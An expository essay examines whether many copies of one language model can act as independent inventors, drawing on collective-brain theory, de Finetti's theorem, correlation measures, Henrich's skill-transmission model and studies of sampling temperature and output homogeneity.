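# Whether copies of one language model can explore as independent inventors

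## Copies of one model as a population of inventors

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers adjust the weights during training and then freeze them. Anyone who has the file of frozen weights can run as many instances of the model as their hardware allows.

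Each running instance is a copy, and there could be a great many of them. *How large of an army could you make*, a forum post about the first AI systems to match human ability, estimates that if such a system arrived around 2050, the hardware that trained it could run about a million copies, each at 100 times human speed. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2022 estimate comes up in the discussion under another post, *Counting AGIs*, put the number at several hundred million copies running for about a year. (A million copies at 100 times human speed do the work of a hundred million people, so the two guesses are closer than they look.)

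These estimates measure labour and leave open how many different ideas it would produce. AI systems can find new things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent results a proof about the equations of fluid flow and faster methods for multiplying matrices. But one copy might have found the same things, given more time. How much the other 999,999 copies add depends on how much their attempts differ from the first copy's.

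### What copies share and where they can differ

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often ones with automatically checkable answers such as mathematics problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Genewein and colleagues write that, over the past year, the later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. The weights are therefore shaped by which answers graders preferred and which methods worked, as well as by human writing.

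Every copy shares all of this. Two copies can differ only in the text in their context and the random draws used in sampling.

The text is the copy's context, which begins with a prompt that gives the task and sometimes a persona ("reason as an economist"). As the copy works, the context grows to include its own output, documents from searches, the results of code and messages from other copies. It also includes notes the copy saved to a file, once the copy reads them back in. After a week on separate projects, two copies may have little text in common.

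Random draws can lead copies to different ideas even when the copies are given the same text. Suppose a model is asked for a new use for old tyres and gives a 60% probability to a token that leads to playgrounds and 3% to one that leads to sandals. Most copies will start on playgrounds and a few in every hundred on sandals. Each token then becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different proposal. Operators can also change the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. In principle, two copies with identical context, settings and draws produce identical text.

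If a developer trains one copy further on new material, its weights change, and it is a different model from then on.

### The collective brain

A large number of inventors may matter because people invent by building on what they learn from others. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) sets out this theory for human societies. It argues that inventions emerge from many people learning from one another, much as thoughts emerge from many neurons, and that no single person need be exceptional. The popular view is instead that a few gifted people have ideas and everyone else adopts them, in which case copying a single genius may be enough.

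They argue that new things come about in three main ways. The first is lucky error, as when Charles Goodyear accidentally brought rubber into contact with a hot stove and found that it toughened instead of melting. The second is recombination, in which one person brings together ideas that had been separate. The third is small improvement: at least 22 people had made incandescent lightbulbs before Edison and Swan. Larger and better connected populations get more of all three because they have more people to make mistakes and more chances for ideas to combine, and because learners can pick better teachers. Henrich's earlier formal model depends on this choice of teacher.

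There is decent evidence of several kinds. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite studies of Oceanic islands, where larger and better connected populations had more numerous and more complex tools, and of cities, where patents rise faster than population. Cities also differ in wealth and in who moves there, so correlations like these could have other causes. Laboratory experiments help with this problem. When participants passed a difficult skill down a chain of "generations", groups whose members could watch more predecessors got better at it, and they combined what they saw from several of them. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on case studies for the claim that luck and recombination drive invention in general, and that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions.

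In this theory, a larger population increases innovation only if people make partly different attempts. If a thousand people all make the same mistake with the rubber, they make only one discovery. Recombination also needs people with different ideas, since two people with the same ideas have nothing new to give each other. The theory lists variance as a factor in the rate of innovation, along with sociality (how many people one can learn from) and the fidelity of copying. Across 68 countries, a wider spread of values and beliefs goes with more innovation. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release on the work, Muthukrishna advises anyone who wants to be more creative to talk to people who disagree with them. There may be few such partners among copies of one model.

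Copies do extremely well on the other two factors, because there can be millions of them and they can pass on what they have learned without loss. A computer can duplicate a copy's memory along with its weights. But sharing so easily could reduce the variance among copies. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that too much connection makes a population more uniform, because everyone imitates the same few successes. They think human societies are still far too loosely connected for this to be a problem, but it might be one for a million copies working from one shared set of notes.

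Their treatment of simultaneous discovery contains a more direct warning. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had read Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on the history of creation, and both had travelled through archipelagos. The theory predicts that inventors with the same exposure will tend to make the same discoveries independently, and copies of a model come out of training with exactly the same exposure.

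### Two expectations about copies

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, imagines companies with AI workers at every level. Patel quotes Henrich on collective brains, takes population size to be the key input to how fast a society comes up with ideas, and concludes that a firm with millions of AIs would get far more chances to innovate. He gave the general picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Some of the variety in these imagined firms comes from specialised offshoots, which would probably have their own weights and so would not strictly be copies.

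In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several of the works that founded modern deep learning, was a guest on Patel's podcast. When Patel brought up the idea of "a million Ilyas in a server", Sutskever began with "I don't know" but expected diminishing returns: "People who think differently, that's what you want." That was an intuition about copies of a person, but his next point bears more closely on language models. Sutskever said that even models from rival companies are much alike because they pretrain on the same data, and that differences only start to appear in the later stages of training. If that is right, copies of one model are even more alike, because they share the later stages too.

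A person reads a tiny part of what humanity has written, and nobody else reads quite the same part. Copies of a model have all had the same training on nearly all of it, so a million of them might be about as inventive as one copy with much more time. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) draws a similar contrast for errors. Individual people often hold mistaken theories, but their mistakes tend to differ from person to person, so pooling many predictions cancels the mistakes out in some settings. The paper cites earlier work that found the responses of language models more uniform than those of human populations.

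Those who expect more from copies have two replies. (A third, that a million like-minded workers would still get a lot done, is surely true, but it concerns labour again.)

One argument is that a single model already contains the variety. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people could hold many of their ways of thinking, and a copy could take up any of them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes a "society of thought" in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The chain contains something like a debate, in which distinct perspectives question and correct one another. The paper reports that reinforcement learning for accuracy alone makes such debates more common, and that priming a model to hold them showed that they account for its advantage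 on hard problems. This is good evidence that one chain of reasoning can contain several points of view, but it leaves open whether the debates differ from one chain to the next. A model might be able to imitate every school of thought and still begin with the same one nearly every time it faces an open question.

The other reply is that copies diverge as they work. If they have lasting memory and different sub-problems, each will build up a context that no other copy has. Evans and colleagues describe agents that already do something like this. An agent with a complex task starts new copies, gives each its own part and then recombines the results. Despite the doubt about literal copies, Sutskever told Patel that competition could have a similar effect, since an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else.

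### The argument for diverse agents

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) explains most fully why the difference matters. The two philosophers argue that deep breakthroughs come from groups whose members approach a problem with different assumptions and methods. They rely on a theorem by Hong and Page, under which a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual experts on sufficiently difficult problems. People with different methods get stuck in different places, so when one gets stuck, another can continue.

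Diversity also keeps some researchers working on unpopular ideas. For decades researchers had two explanations of peptic ulcers, excess acid and bacterial infection. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on that explanation nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and by 1984 they had evidence that it was correct. If everyone had judged the 1954 study the same way, there would have been no dissenters. Copies of one model seem to risk this uniformity, because their first reading of any evidence comes from the same weights.

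Singer and Garzino Demo then distinguish three ways in which AI agents can differ: in their random draws, in the perspective that a prompt gives them, and in their constitution, meaning the data and architecture behind the model. Copies can differ in the first two ways but, by definition, not in the third. The paper is not entirely clear about how much the first two help. They warn that a single model playing several roles is not good enough, because a gap in its training data (about some chemical interaction, say) will generally be present in all of its internal critics. But they later write that prompting one agent as an economist and another as a political theorist produces radically different stances and brings the benefits of diversity without a second model.

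Perhaps both can be true. A prompt changes which parts of its knowledge a copy uses, but it adds nothing to what the weights contain. Personas might therefore help copies that are stuck in a habitual approach, but not copies that lack a fact they need. This is a guess, and the paper has no experiments on language models to test it. Its argument is based on mathematical models of problem solving and the history of human science.

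Genewein and colleagues suggest that the collective intelligence of human organisations comes mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. Today's groups of AI agents often benefit from working in parallel, but their specialisation tends to be superficial. Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" whether a group of identical models with different prompts or contexts can get the benefits of diversity.

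### How many inventors are N copies worth?

Much of this disagreement is about a quantity, so experiments can address it. Suppose N copies work on a problem with a given purpose, such as finding at least one solution that works. The quantity is the number of independent inventors, each exactly as able as one copy, who would have done as well. Inventors are independent if learning how some of them fared doesn't change the others' chances of success. The number is N if the copies are fully independent, and one if they all come back with the same idea, however large N is.

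Holding ability fixed matters because a million copies of a brilliant model could achieve a great deal through brilliance alone. The answer may also change with the purpose, the problem and N. For example, the tenth copy might add nearly as much as the first, while the millionth adds almost nothing. Someone who shares Sutskever's doubt should expect the number of equivalent inventors to level off early as copies are added, while someone who expects copies to diverge should expect it to keep rising, at least once the copies have done different work. N human inventors would also score below N on this measure. Darwin and Wallace, having read the same books, may have been worth little more than one inventor on the question of natural selection.

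## What independence means for attempts at a problem

Suppose an operator gives a thousand copies of a model the same unsolved problem and the same prompt, and the copies work without contact. Whether their attempts are independent depends on what one already knows, so the same attempts can be independent given one set of facts and dependent given another.

### Independent given p, correlated without it

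Once the operator has fixed the weights, prompt, temperature and problem, every sampled attempt has the same probability p of solving the problem. Each copy makes its own random draws, so one copy's failure doesn't change the next copy's chance of success, just as one toss of a biased coin doesn't affect the next. Statisticians call this conditional independence, because the attempts are independent given p. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found that the success rate on each problem was almost unchanged across five separate runs of a small model.

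The second claim concerns people who don't know p, which for an unsolved problem means everyone. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Before any copy has run, the chance that a given copy succeeds is 0.5. If the first copy succeeds, p is probably 0.9, and the chance that the second succeeds rises to 0.82. If the first copy fails, that chance falls to 0.18. The chance changes because the first result is evidence about p, which is the same for both copies, even though the first copy has no influence on the second.

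The previous section defined inventors as independent if learning how some of them fared doesn't change the chances of the others. Copies fail this test unless p is already known. It is the right test for somebody deciding whether to run a million copies on a problem, because they must decide without knowing p.

Conditional independence is a rather weak property, because nearly every group of people who never meet has it. If one knew everything that each of a hundred human inventors had read, believed and was inclined to try, their successes would be independent too. But one would need to know a hundred chances of success, one for each person, whereas the copies all share a single chance.

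The same structure appears across a list of problems when p varies from one problem to the next. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which predicts how often models answer correctly within a token limit, treats each question as having its own hidden probability and repeated samples on that question as independent given that probability. Anyone who sees only the successes and failures will find that attempts at the same question tend to have the same result.

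Bay and Yearick base this picture on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which assumes only that the order of the attempts doesn't matter and that one could always add more of them. The attempts then behave exactly as if someone first picked a hidden success rate and then tossed a coin with that rate for each attempt. The correlation between two attempts can therefore be zero or positive but never negative, so copies that work in isolation from the same prompt can at best match independent attempts with the same average chance of success. To do better, they need some way to avoid what the others are doing, such as seeing one another's attempts or receiving different instructions.

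### What it costs to share one p

To put a number on the loss, imagine a large pool of possible inventors. Each has a personal chance p of solving the problem, and the average over the pool is E[p]. An operator who picks N inventors at random gets N separate values of p. As far as the operator can tell, each inventor succeeds with probability E[p], and one inventor's result carries no information about another's. The chance that at least one succeeds is

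1 − (1 − E[p])^N.

An operator who picks one member of the pool and makes N copies gets a single value of p, which applies to all of them. Given p, the chance that every copy fails is (1 − p)^N. Averaging over the values that p might have had, the chance of at least one success is

1 − E[(1 − p)^N].

With two attempts, the chance that both inventors fail is (1 − E[p])². The chance that both copies fail is E[(1 − p)²], which is higher by exactly the variance of p because the copies share the same p. For larger N, the copies' chance of total failure is also at least as high as the inventors'. This is because (1 − p)^N bends upwards as p changes, and by Jensen's inequality the average of an upward-bending curve is never below the curve's value at the average. The two chances are equal only if N is 1 or p has no spread.

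How large the gap is depends on the shape of the spread. Take 100 attempts and an average p of 0.01. Independent inventors have a 63% chance of at least one success however p is spread, since only the average enters their formula. The copies' chance varies a lot:

| Possible values of p, all with average 0.01 | Chance that 100 copies succeed at least once | Independent inventors with the same chance |
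|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 63% | 100 |
| Spread as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% | about 24 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 1% | 1 |

In the last row the model can solve the problem either every time or never, so the other 99 copies add nothing. The middle row is perhaps the most realistic. It uses a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with most of its weight near zero. About half the time p is below one in ten thousand, and about one time in forty it is above a tenth. A hundred copies will almost certainly solve the problem if p is a tenth, but they will almost certainly fail if p is one in a million.

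In the middle case, adding copies keeps helping, but very slowly. With 10,000 copies, the chance of a success is 50%, the same as with about 69 independent inventors. With a million copies, it is 69%, the same as with about 115. Each tenfold increase in copies adds the equivalent of roughly 23 more inventors. The equivalent number of inventors never levels off, which counts against the simplest version of the diminishing-returns view.

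A similar pattern appears in real data. On any one problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt. Yet earlier work had found that the failure rate averaged over a set of problems shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the records of a family of small models on 128 competition mathematics problems and confirmed the fast decline on each problem separately. The average falls slowly because of the few problems on which p is tiny, which account for nearly all of the remaining failures after enough attempts.

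They also proved that the average failure rate falls as a power of k if the distribution of p follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. For a Beta distribution whose first parameter is a, failures fall as k^−a. Bay and Yearick point out that halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts. With a = 0.1, as in the table, that is about a thousand times as many.

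The same calculation applies to a single open research problem, but the distribution of p then describes what someone believes about that problem instead of how p varies across a set of exam questions with known answers. The probability this distribution gives to values of p near zero matters most. A language model that samples without cutting off unlikely tokens gives every possible text some probability, so p is never exactly zero, but if p is one in a trillion, a million copies will almost certainly all fail. A gap in the training data, which every copy shares, can make p that small.

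The comparison is too favorable to people, because a hundred real inventors would probably fall short of 63% too. The inventors in the formula draw their chances separately, but real inventors all face the same problem, and some problems are hard for everybody. Real inventors also share influences, as Darwin and Wallace did. Part of the spread in p therefore comes from the problem's difficulty and would correlate the attempts of any group. Only the part that comes from this model's habits and gaps is specific to copies.

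### Averaging and search

The usual measure of how much attempts have in common is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. Suppose each attempt gets a score, and think of the score as an overall average, plus a part that every attempt at that problem shares, plus a part of its own. Then ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from the shared part. It runs from 0, when the attempts have nothing in common beyond the overall average, to 1, when all attempts at a problem get the same score. For plain success and failure it works out as

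ρ = Var(p) / (E[p](1 − E[p])).

In the example where p was 0.9 or 0.1, this gives 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. That agrees with the rise in the second copy's chance from 0.5 to 0.82 after the first success, which is 64% of the way to certainty.

The value of ρ depends on both the model and the set of problems. If the model had the same chance of success on every problem in the set, ρ would be zero, even if all the copies approached each problem in exactly the same way. We can also infer little from ρ about how many independent inventors the copies are equivalent to unless we know their purpose, because the same ρ has very different effects on averaging and on search.

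Averaging is the purpose when many attempts estimate one quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Each copy's own error tends to cancel against the others', but the shared error stays however many copies there are. If the variance of one estimate is 1, the variance of the average of N estimates is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. The average of m independent estimates has variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number

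m = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to correct for the likeness of people who live close together. (Five members of one household tell a pollster less than five strangers do.) At ρ = 0.1 the cap is ten, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the hundredth draw adds less than a hundredth of an independent one. At ρ = 0.9 the cap is 1.11, and a thousand draws have already reached it to two decimal places.

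Values that high do occur. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested both claims of this section on the same answers. Teams of identical models answered questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On a given question, teammates' errors were uncorrelated, and the teams did about as well as independent draws from the model's answers to that question. Measured across questions, ρ had a median of 0.906, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), models judged whether answers were correct. On the balanced half of the test, ten repeated judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

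These numbers don't apply directly to invention. An inventor who fails 999 times and succeeds once has succeeded, so the best attempt matters rather than the average one.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that any two attempts have correlation ρ. One can then build each score from independent pieces: √ρ times a draw that all the attempts share, plus √(1 − ρ) times a draw of the attempt's own. The shared piece raises or lowers everyone equally, so it has no effect on which attempt is best or on how far the best stands above the rest. The expected gain of the best attempt over the mean is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. (This is a simple case of a result in Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, which derives the moments of ranked, equally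 correlated scores from those of independent ones.)

The gain for independent scores has no simple formula, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values. The best of two draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of four 1.03. For a thousand draws the figure is about 3.24. At ρ = 0.9 the multiplier √(1 − ρ) is 0.316, which reduces 3.24 to 1.02, almost exactly the value for four independent draws. The same steps for other numbers of draws give the following, all at ρ = 0.9:

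| Draws | Worth for averaging | Expected gain of the best draw | Worth for search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.49 | just under 2 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.79 | just under 3 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.02 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.11 | 1.54 | about 10 |

The last column keeps growing, while the averaging column stops growing almost immediately. Still, the gain from a million copies is small. This depends partly on the normal distribution, which makes very high scores extremely rare. If the copies' own contributions were occasionally enormous, as the value of inventions may be, many draws would help more.

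These figures are averages over the shared draw, but the operator gets only one shared draw per problem. At ρ = 0.9, a shared draw one standard deviation below average lowers every attempt by 0.95 of a standard deviation, which cancels nearly all of the expected gain from a thousand copies. A draw at least that low happens about one time in six, a risk that a thousand independent inventors don't face.

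Noise also affects averaging and search differently. Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that a model which answers more erratically will show a lower ρ even though its shared error is as large as before. The added noise doesn't improve an average, but it can help a search if the typical attempt doesn't get too much worse, because a wider spread of attempts includes better ones as well as worse ones.

Search requires a way to recognise the good attempt. Anyone can see whether a lamp lights up, and a computer can check a formal proof. Without such a check, the operator has to choose among the attempts in some other way, for instance by taking the most common answer. Bay and Yearick report that when a small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. If the model's most likely answer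 to a problem is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote. When ideas take years to judge, a large group of copies might produce the right one without anybody being able to tell.

### The best of many learners

The collective-brain theory from the previous section depends on the best of many draws. Joseph Henrich had already set out the mathematics in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost tools that their ancestors had. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the Tasmanian record more than 3,000 years earlier.

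In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up worse than the teacher by an amount α. But learners err differently, and by luck or experiment a few end up better. The parameter β measures how widely their results scatter. In the next round everyone copies the new best person. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that often describes the largest of many random values, and derives the average change in skill per round:

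change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners and picking the best. Skill accumulates if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires N to be larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that number the skill decays, even though individuals keep reinventing parts of it. In one of Henrich's examples, when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a complex skill goes from slowly improving to declining, while a simpler skill keeps improving.

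Critics have offered other explanations of the Tasmanian record, such as a sensible adjustment to the climate, and one archaeologist doubts that the Tasmanians ever fished at all. Henrich answers that people in similar or harsher climates kept the tools in question. His model also makes the generous assumption that every learner can tell who is best. These disputes do not affect the model's logic, which is what matters for copies of a language model. Henrich got similar thresholds with a different distribution.

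β is the important parameter here. Henrich describes a skill that is hard to imitate, so α is large, but where people "tend to make the same kinds of mistakes", so β is small. The number of learners needed then rises steeply. The process depends on variation in how people misunderstand their teacher. With perfect copying, both parameters are zero and nothing changes.

Henrich's learners err independently, but the model extends easily to learners whose errors are partly shared. Each learner's error is then the sum of a shift common to the whole group in that round and a personal draw, with the common shift accounting for a fraction ρ of the variance. The common shift moves everyone up or down together and averages out over many rounds. Only the personal draws lift the best learner above the rest, and their spread is β√(1 − ρ) instead of β. The factor √(1 − ρ) is the same as for normal scores.

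The threshold rises steeply with ρ. If α is seven times β, independent learners need a group of about 600 for the skill to improve. The group must be about 11,000 at ρ = 0.5 and about 2.3 billion at ρ = 0.9.

Copies of a language model may not face the threshold, because they can pass on a file without losing anything, which would make α close to zero. Any number of copies would then make progress, and the correlation would affect only the speed. In this model, at ρ = 0.9, an operator with a thousand copies would slightly more than triple the speed by making their errors independent, but would not quite double it by increasing the number of copies to a million.

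### Repeated ideas

So far, each attempt has counted as a success, a failure or a score. Another measure is the number of different ideas a group of copies produces, which is closer to what people usually mean by exploring. The copies can repeat ideas heavily even if every draw is independent and all the probabilities are known.

Suppose that a problem has 101 possible approaches and that 100 copies each pick one independently. If each copy has probability q of picking a given approach, the chance that none of them picks it is (1 − q)^100, so the expected number of different approaches picked is the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^100 over all 101. If the approaches are equally likely, the copies find about 64 of them on average. If one approach has probability 0.9 and each of the others 0.001, the copies almost certainly find the favourite but average only between nine and ten of the others, or about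 10 approaches in all. Finding 64 would then take about a thousand copies, because about nine in ten would pick the favourite.

Which of these two cases applies depends on the model's probabilities for whole approaches. These probabilities can be very uneven even when the texts look varied. For example, a hundred differently worded proposals may all describe the same playground made of old tyres.

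Suppose that exactly one of the 101 approaches works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that the copies find it is the expected number of different approaches they try divided by 101, which is 63% in the even case and about 10% in the lopsided one. The shared p averages 1/101 in both cases. It stays at 1/101 in the even case whichever approach works, but in the lopsided case it is 0.9 if the favourite works and 0.001 otherwise. This variation makes ρ about 0.8 in the lopsided case, where the hundred copies are about as likely to find the working approach as 11 independent inventors.

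People have favourites too. Suppose 100 human inventors are as stubborn as the lopsided copies, so that each tries a favourite approach with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.001, but each person's favourite is a separate random pick from the 101. Each inventor then has a 1 in 101 chance of trying the approach that works, independently of the others. The group's chance of finding it is 63% again, even though every inventor is strongly biased, because their biases differ.

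An operator who could list all 101 approaches in advance would do even better by assigning a different one to each of the 100 copies, which would find the working approach 99% of the time. De Finetti's theorem does not cover this kind of coordination, which requires a list that nobody has for an open problem.

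## Random sampling from a single prompt

The simplest way to run many copies is to give them all the same prompt and rely on random sampling to make their answers differ. The operator doesn't have to list approaches or invent personas in advance. The number of different ideas depends on the model's probabilities and on how the program samples from them, which the operator can partly control.

### Temperature and cut-offs

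A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. The program divides each score by the temperature t, raises e to the result, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A token with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/t).

Suppose the model looking for a new use for old tyres has only two possible tokens, one that leads to playgrounds, with a score of 3, and one that leads to sandals, with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the odds in favour of playgrounds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, and sandals have a probability of 5%. At temperature 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1, and the probability of sandals rises to 18%. At temperature 0.5, the odds are about 400 to 1. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Playgrounds are more likely than sandals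 at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes their order.

Many programs also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps a token only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Programs usually apply the temperature before the cutoff. In that order, top-p with p = 0.9 removes sandals at temperature 1, because playgrounds alone have 95%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes them too. At temperature 2, both rules keep sandals.

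With cut-offs, some approaches may therefore be impossible to reach from a given prompt, however many copies run.

### Why high temperatures damage the text first

Operators use cut-offs because the temperature applies to every token, but only a few tokens in a proposal determine its idea. Grammar, spelling or plain sense leaves little choice for most of the others.

In a made-up but typical case, the sensible token at an ordinary point in a sentence has a probability of 99.9%, and 50,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At temperature 1.5, the combined probability of the wrong tokens rises to 27%, but playgrounds are still favoured over sandals by about 7 to 1, down from 20 to 1. Even at temperature 1.2, a proposal of 200 tokens would contain about four errors. Each error also becomes part of the context, so the model has to continue from it.

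Real probabilities are less even than this, but usually far more tokens would spoil a sentence than would start a different idea. Min-p is meant to help with this problem. In this example, it would keep the sandals at temperature 2 and drop all 50,000 wrong tokens.

### Different words for the same idea

Even when the text stays sound, much of the randomness may affect only the wording, as with the hundred proposals for one playground in the previous section. The few tokens that determine the idea can stay the same across samples while the rest vary.

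When the answer is a single word, as in a word-association task, choosing a different word also means choosing a different idea. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), language models produced word associations for a list of cues. As the temperature rose, their answers became more varied and generally less typical of what people say.

For longer texts, researchers usually compare embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers and is trained to give texts with related meanings similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. To measure the similarity of a whole set, researchers average this score over all pairs. The score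 reflects topic, format and style as well as the idea, so texts with different ideas can still score as similar.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that would sell to college students for under $50. GPT-4's ideas were much more similar to one another. To test whether writing style explained the difference, a language model rephrased all 400 ideas in the same style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference remained, so most of it came from what the ideas were about.

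### Tests of higher temperatures

An early test found little benefit from temperature. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2. Judged by their embeddings, the high-temperature stories covered a range little wider than the low-temperature ones, although a small sample was more likely to include an unusual story at high temperature. Thirty-six readers rated 31 of the stories. Each one-unit increase in temperature was associated with novelty ratings about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, and with stories that were harder to follow. The test used only one prompt and one model, which is now old, and sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens at each step because the text would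 otherwise have become incoherent.

Later tests on product ideas are more informative because they include a human comparison. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's score from 0.618 to 0.679, about two-fifths of the way to the 0.773 scored by the students' ideas. Even at temperature 0 the ideas varied, probably because the model wrote them in batches of a hundred. At temperatures above 1, the output often turned into nonsense.

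*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests temperatures above 1 and measures diversity by sorting ideas into categories instead of comparing embeddings. Among 990 ideas, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and distinct combinations of categories from 89 to 97. The same number of human ideas covered 28 categories and 209 combinations, so the increase in temperature closed about a fifteenth of the gap in combinations. At temperature 2.0, the text was too garbled to categorise.

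These results are fairly consistent. At temperature 1, the program draws from the model's own probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore recovers variety that the model already had, while raising it further mostly adds noise. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of models in conversation, found that the meaning of what they wrote generally moved furthest at intermediate temperatures.

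*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that diversity kept rising as the temperature increased from 0.2 to 2.0, with 15 samples at each setting. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as having it think in English at 2.0. If so, changing the languages the copies think in can increase diversity as much as doubling the temperature, without the risk that a higher temperature will degrade the text.

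Operators may not have the choice anyway. The reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol, for one, offers no temperature setting.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the best-known measurement of how much copies repeat themselves. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and picked 100 for close study, such as requests for a metaphor about time, a motto for a social media page or a short description of a phone case. None of the 100 has a single right answer. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and the paper examines 25 of these models in detail.

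For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The researchers then tried min-p at temperature 2.0. Extreme repetition became rarer, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Their wording suggests that the 61.2% counts pairs, while the earlier 79% counts averages, so the drop may not mean much. They describe the original settings as about as random as sampling can get without becoming incoherent. That seems a little strong, because top-p at 0.9 can discard up to a tenth of the probability at every token, and rare ideas may start with the discarded tokens.

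Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases for the phone case, such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they might all have come from one if every model had its own style and ideas.

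Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the measurement with 15 newer models and got nearly the same level of similarity, an average of 0.805, but they dispute what it means. Two answers to the same request are bound to share a topic, a language and a rough length, so random pairs of answers to different requests are a very weak baseline. A fairer comparison is with pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In the original data, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how one separates the ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

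So a pair with similarity above 0.8 may well contain two different ideas. Still, 61.2% is two to three times what different ideas alone would give. The similarity figures show repetition, but we can't use them to count a model's ideas.

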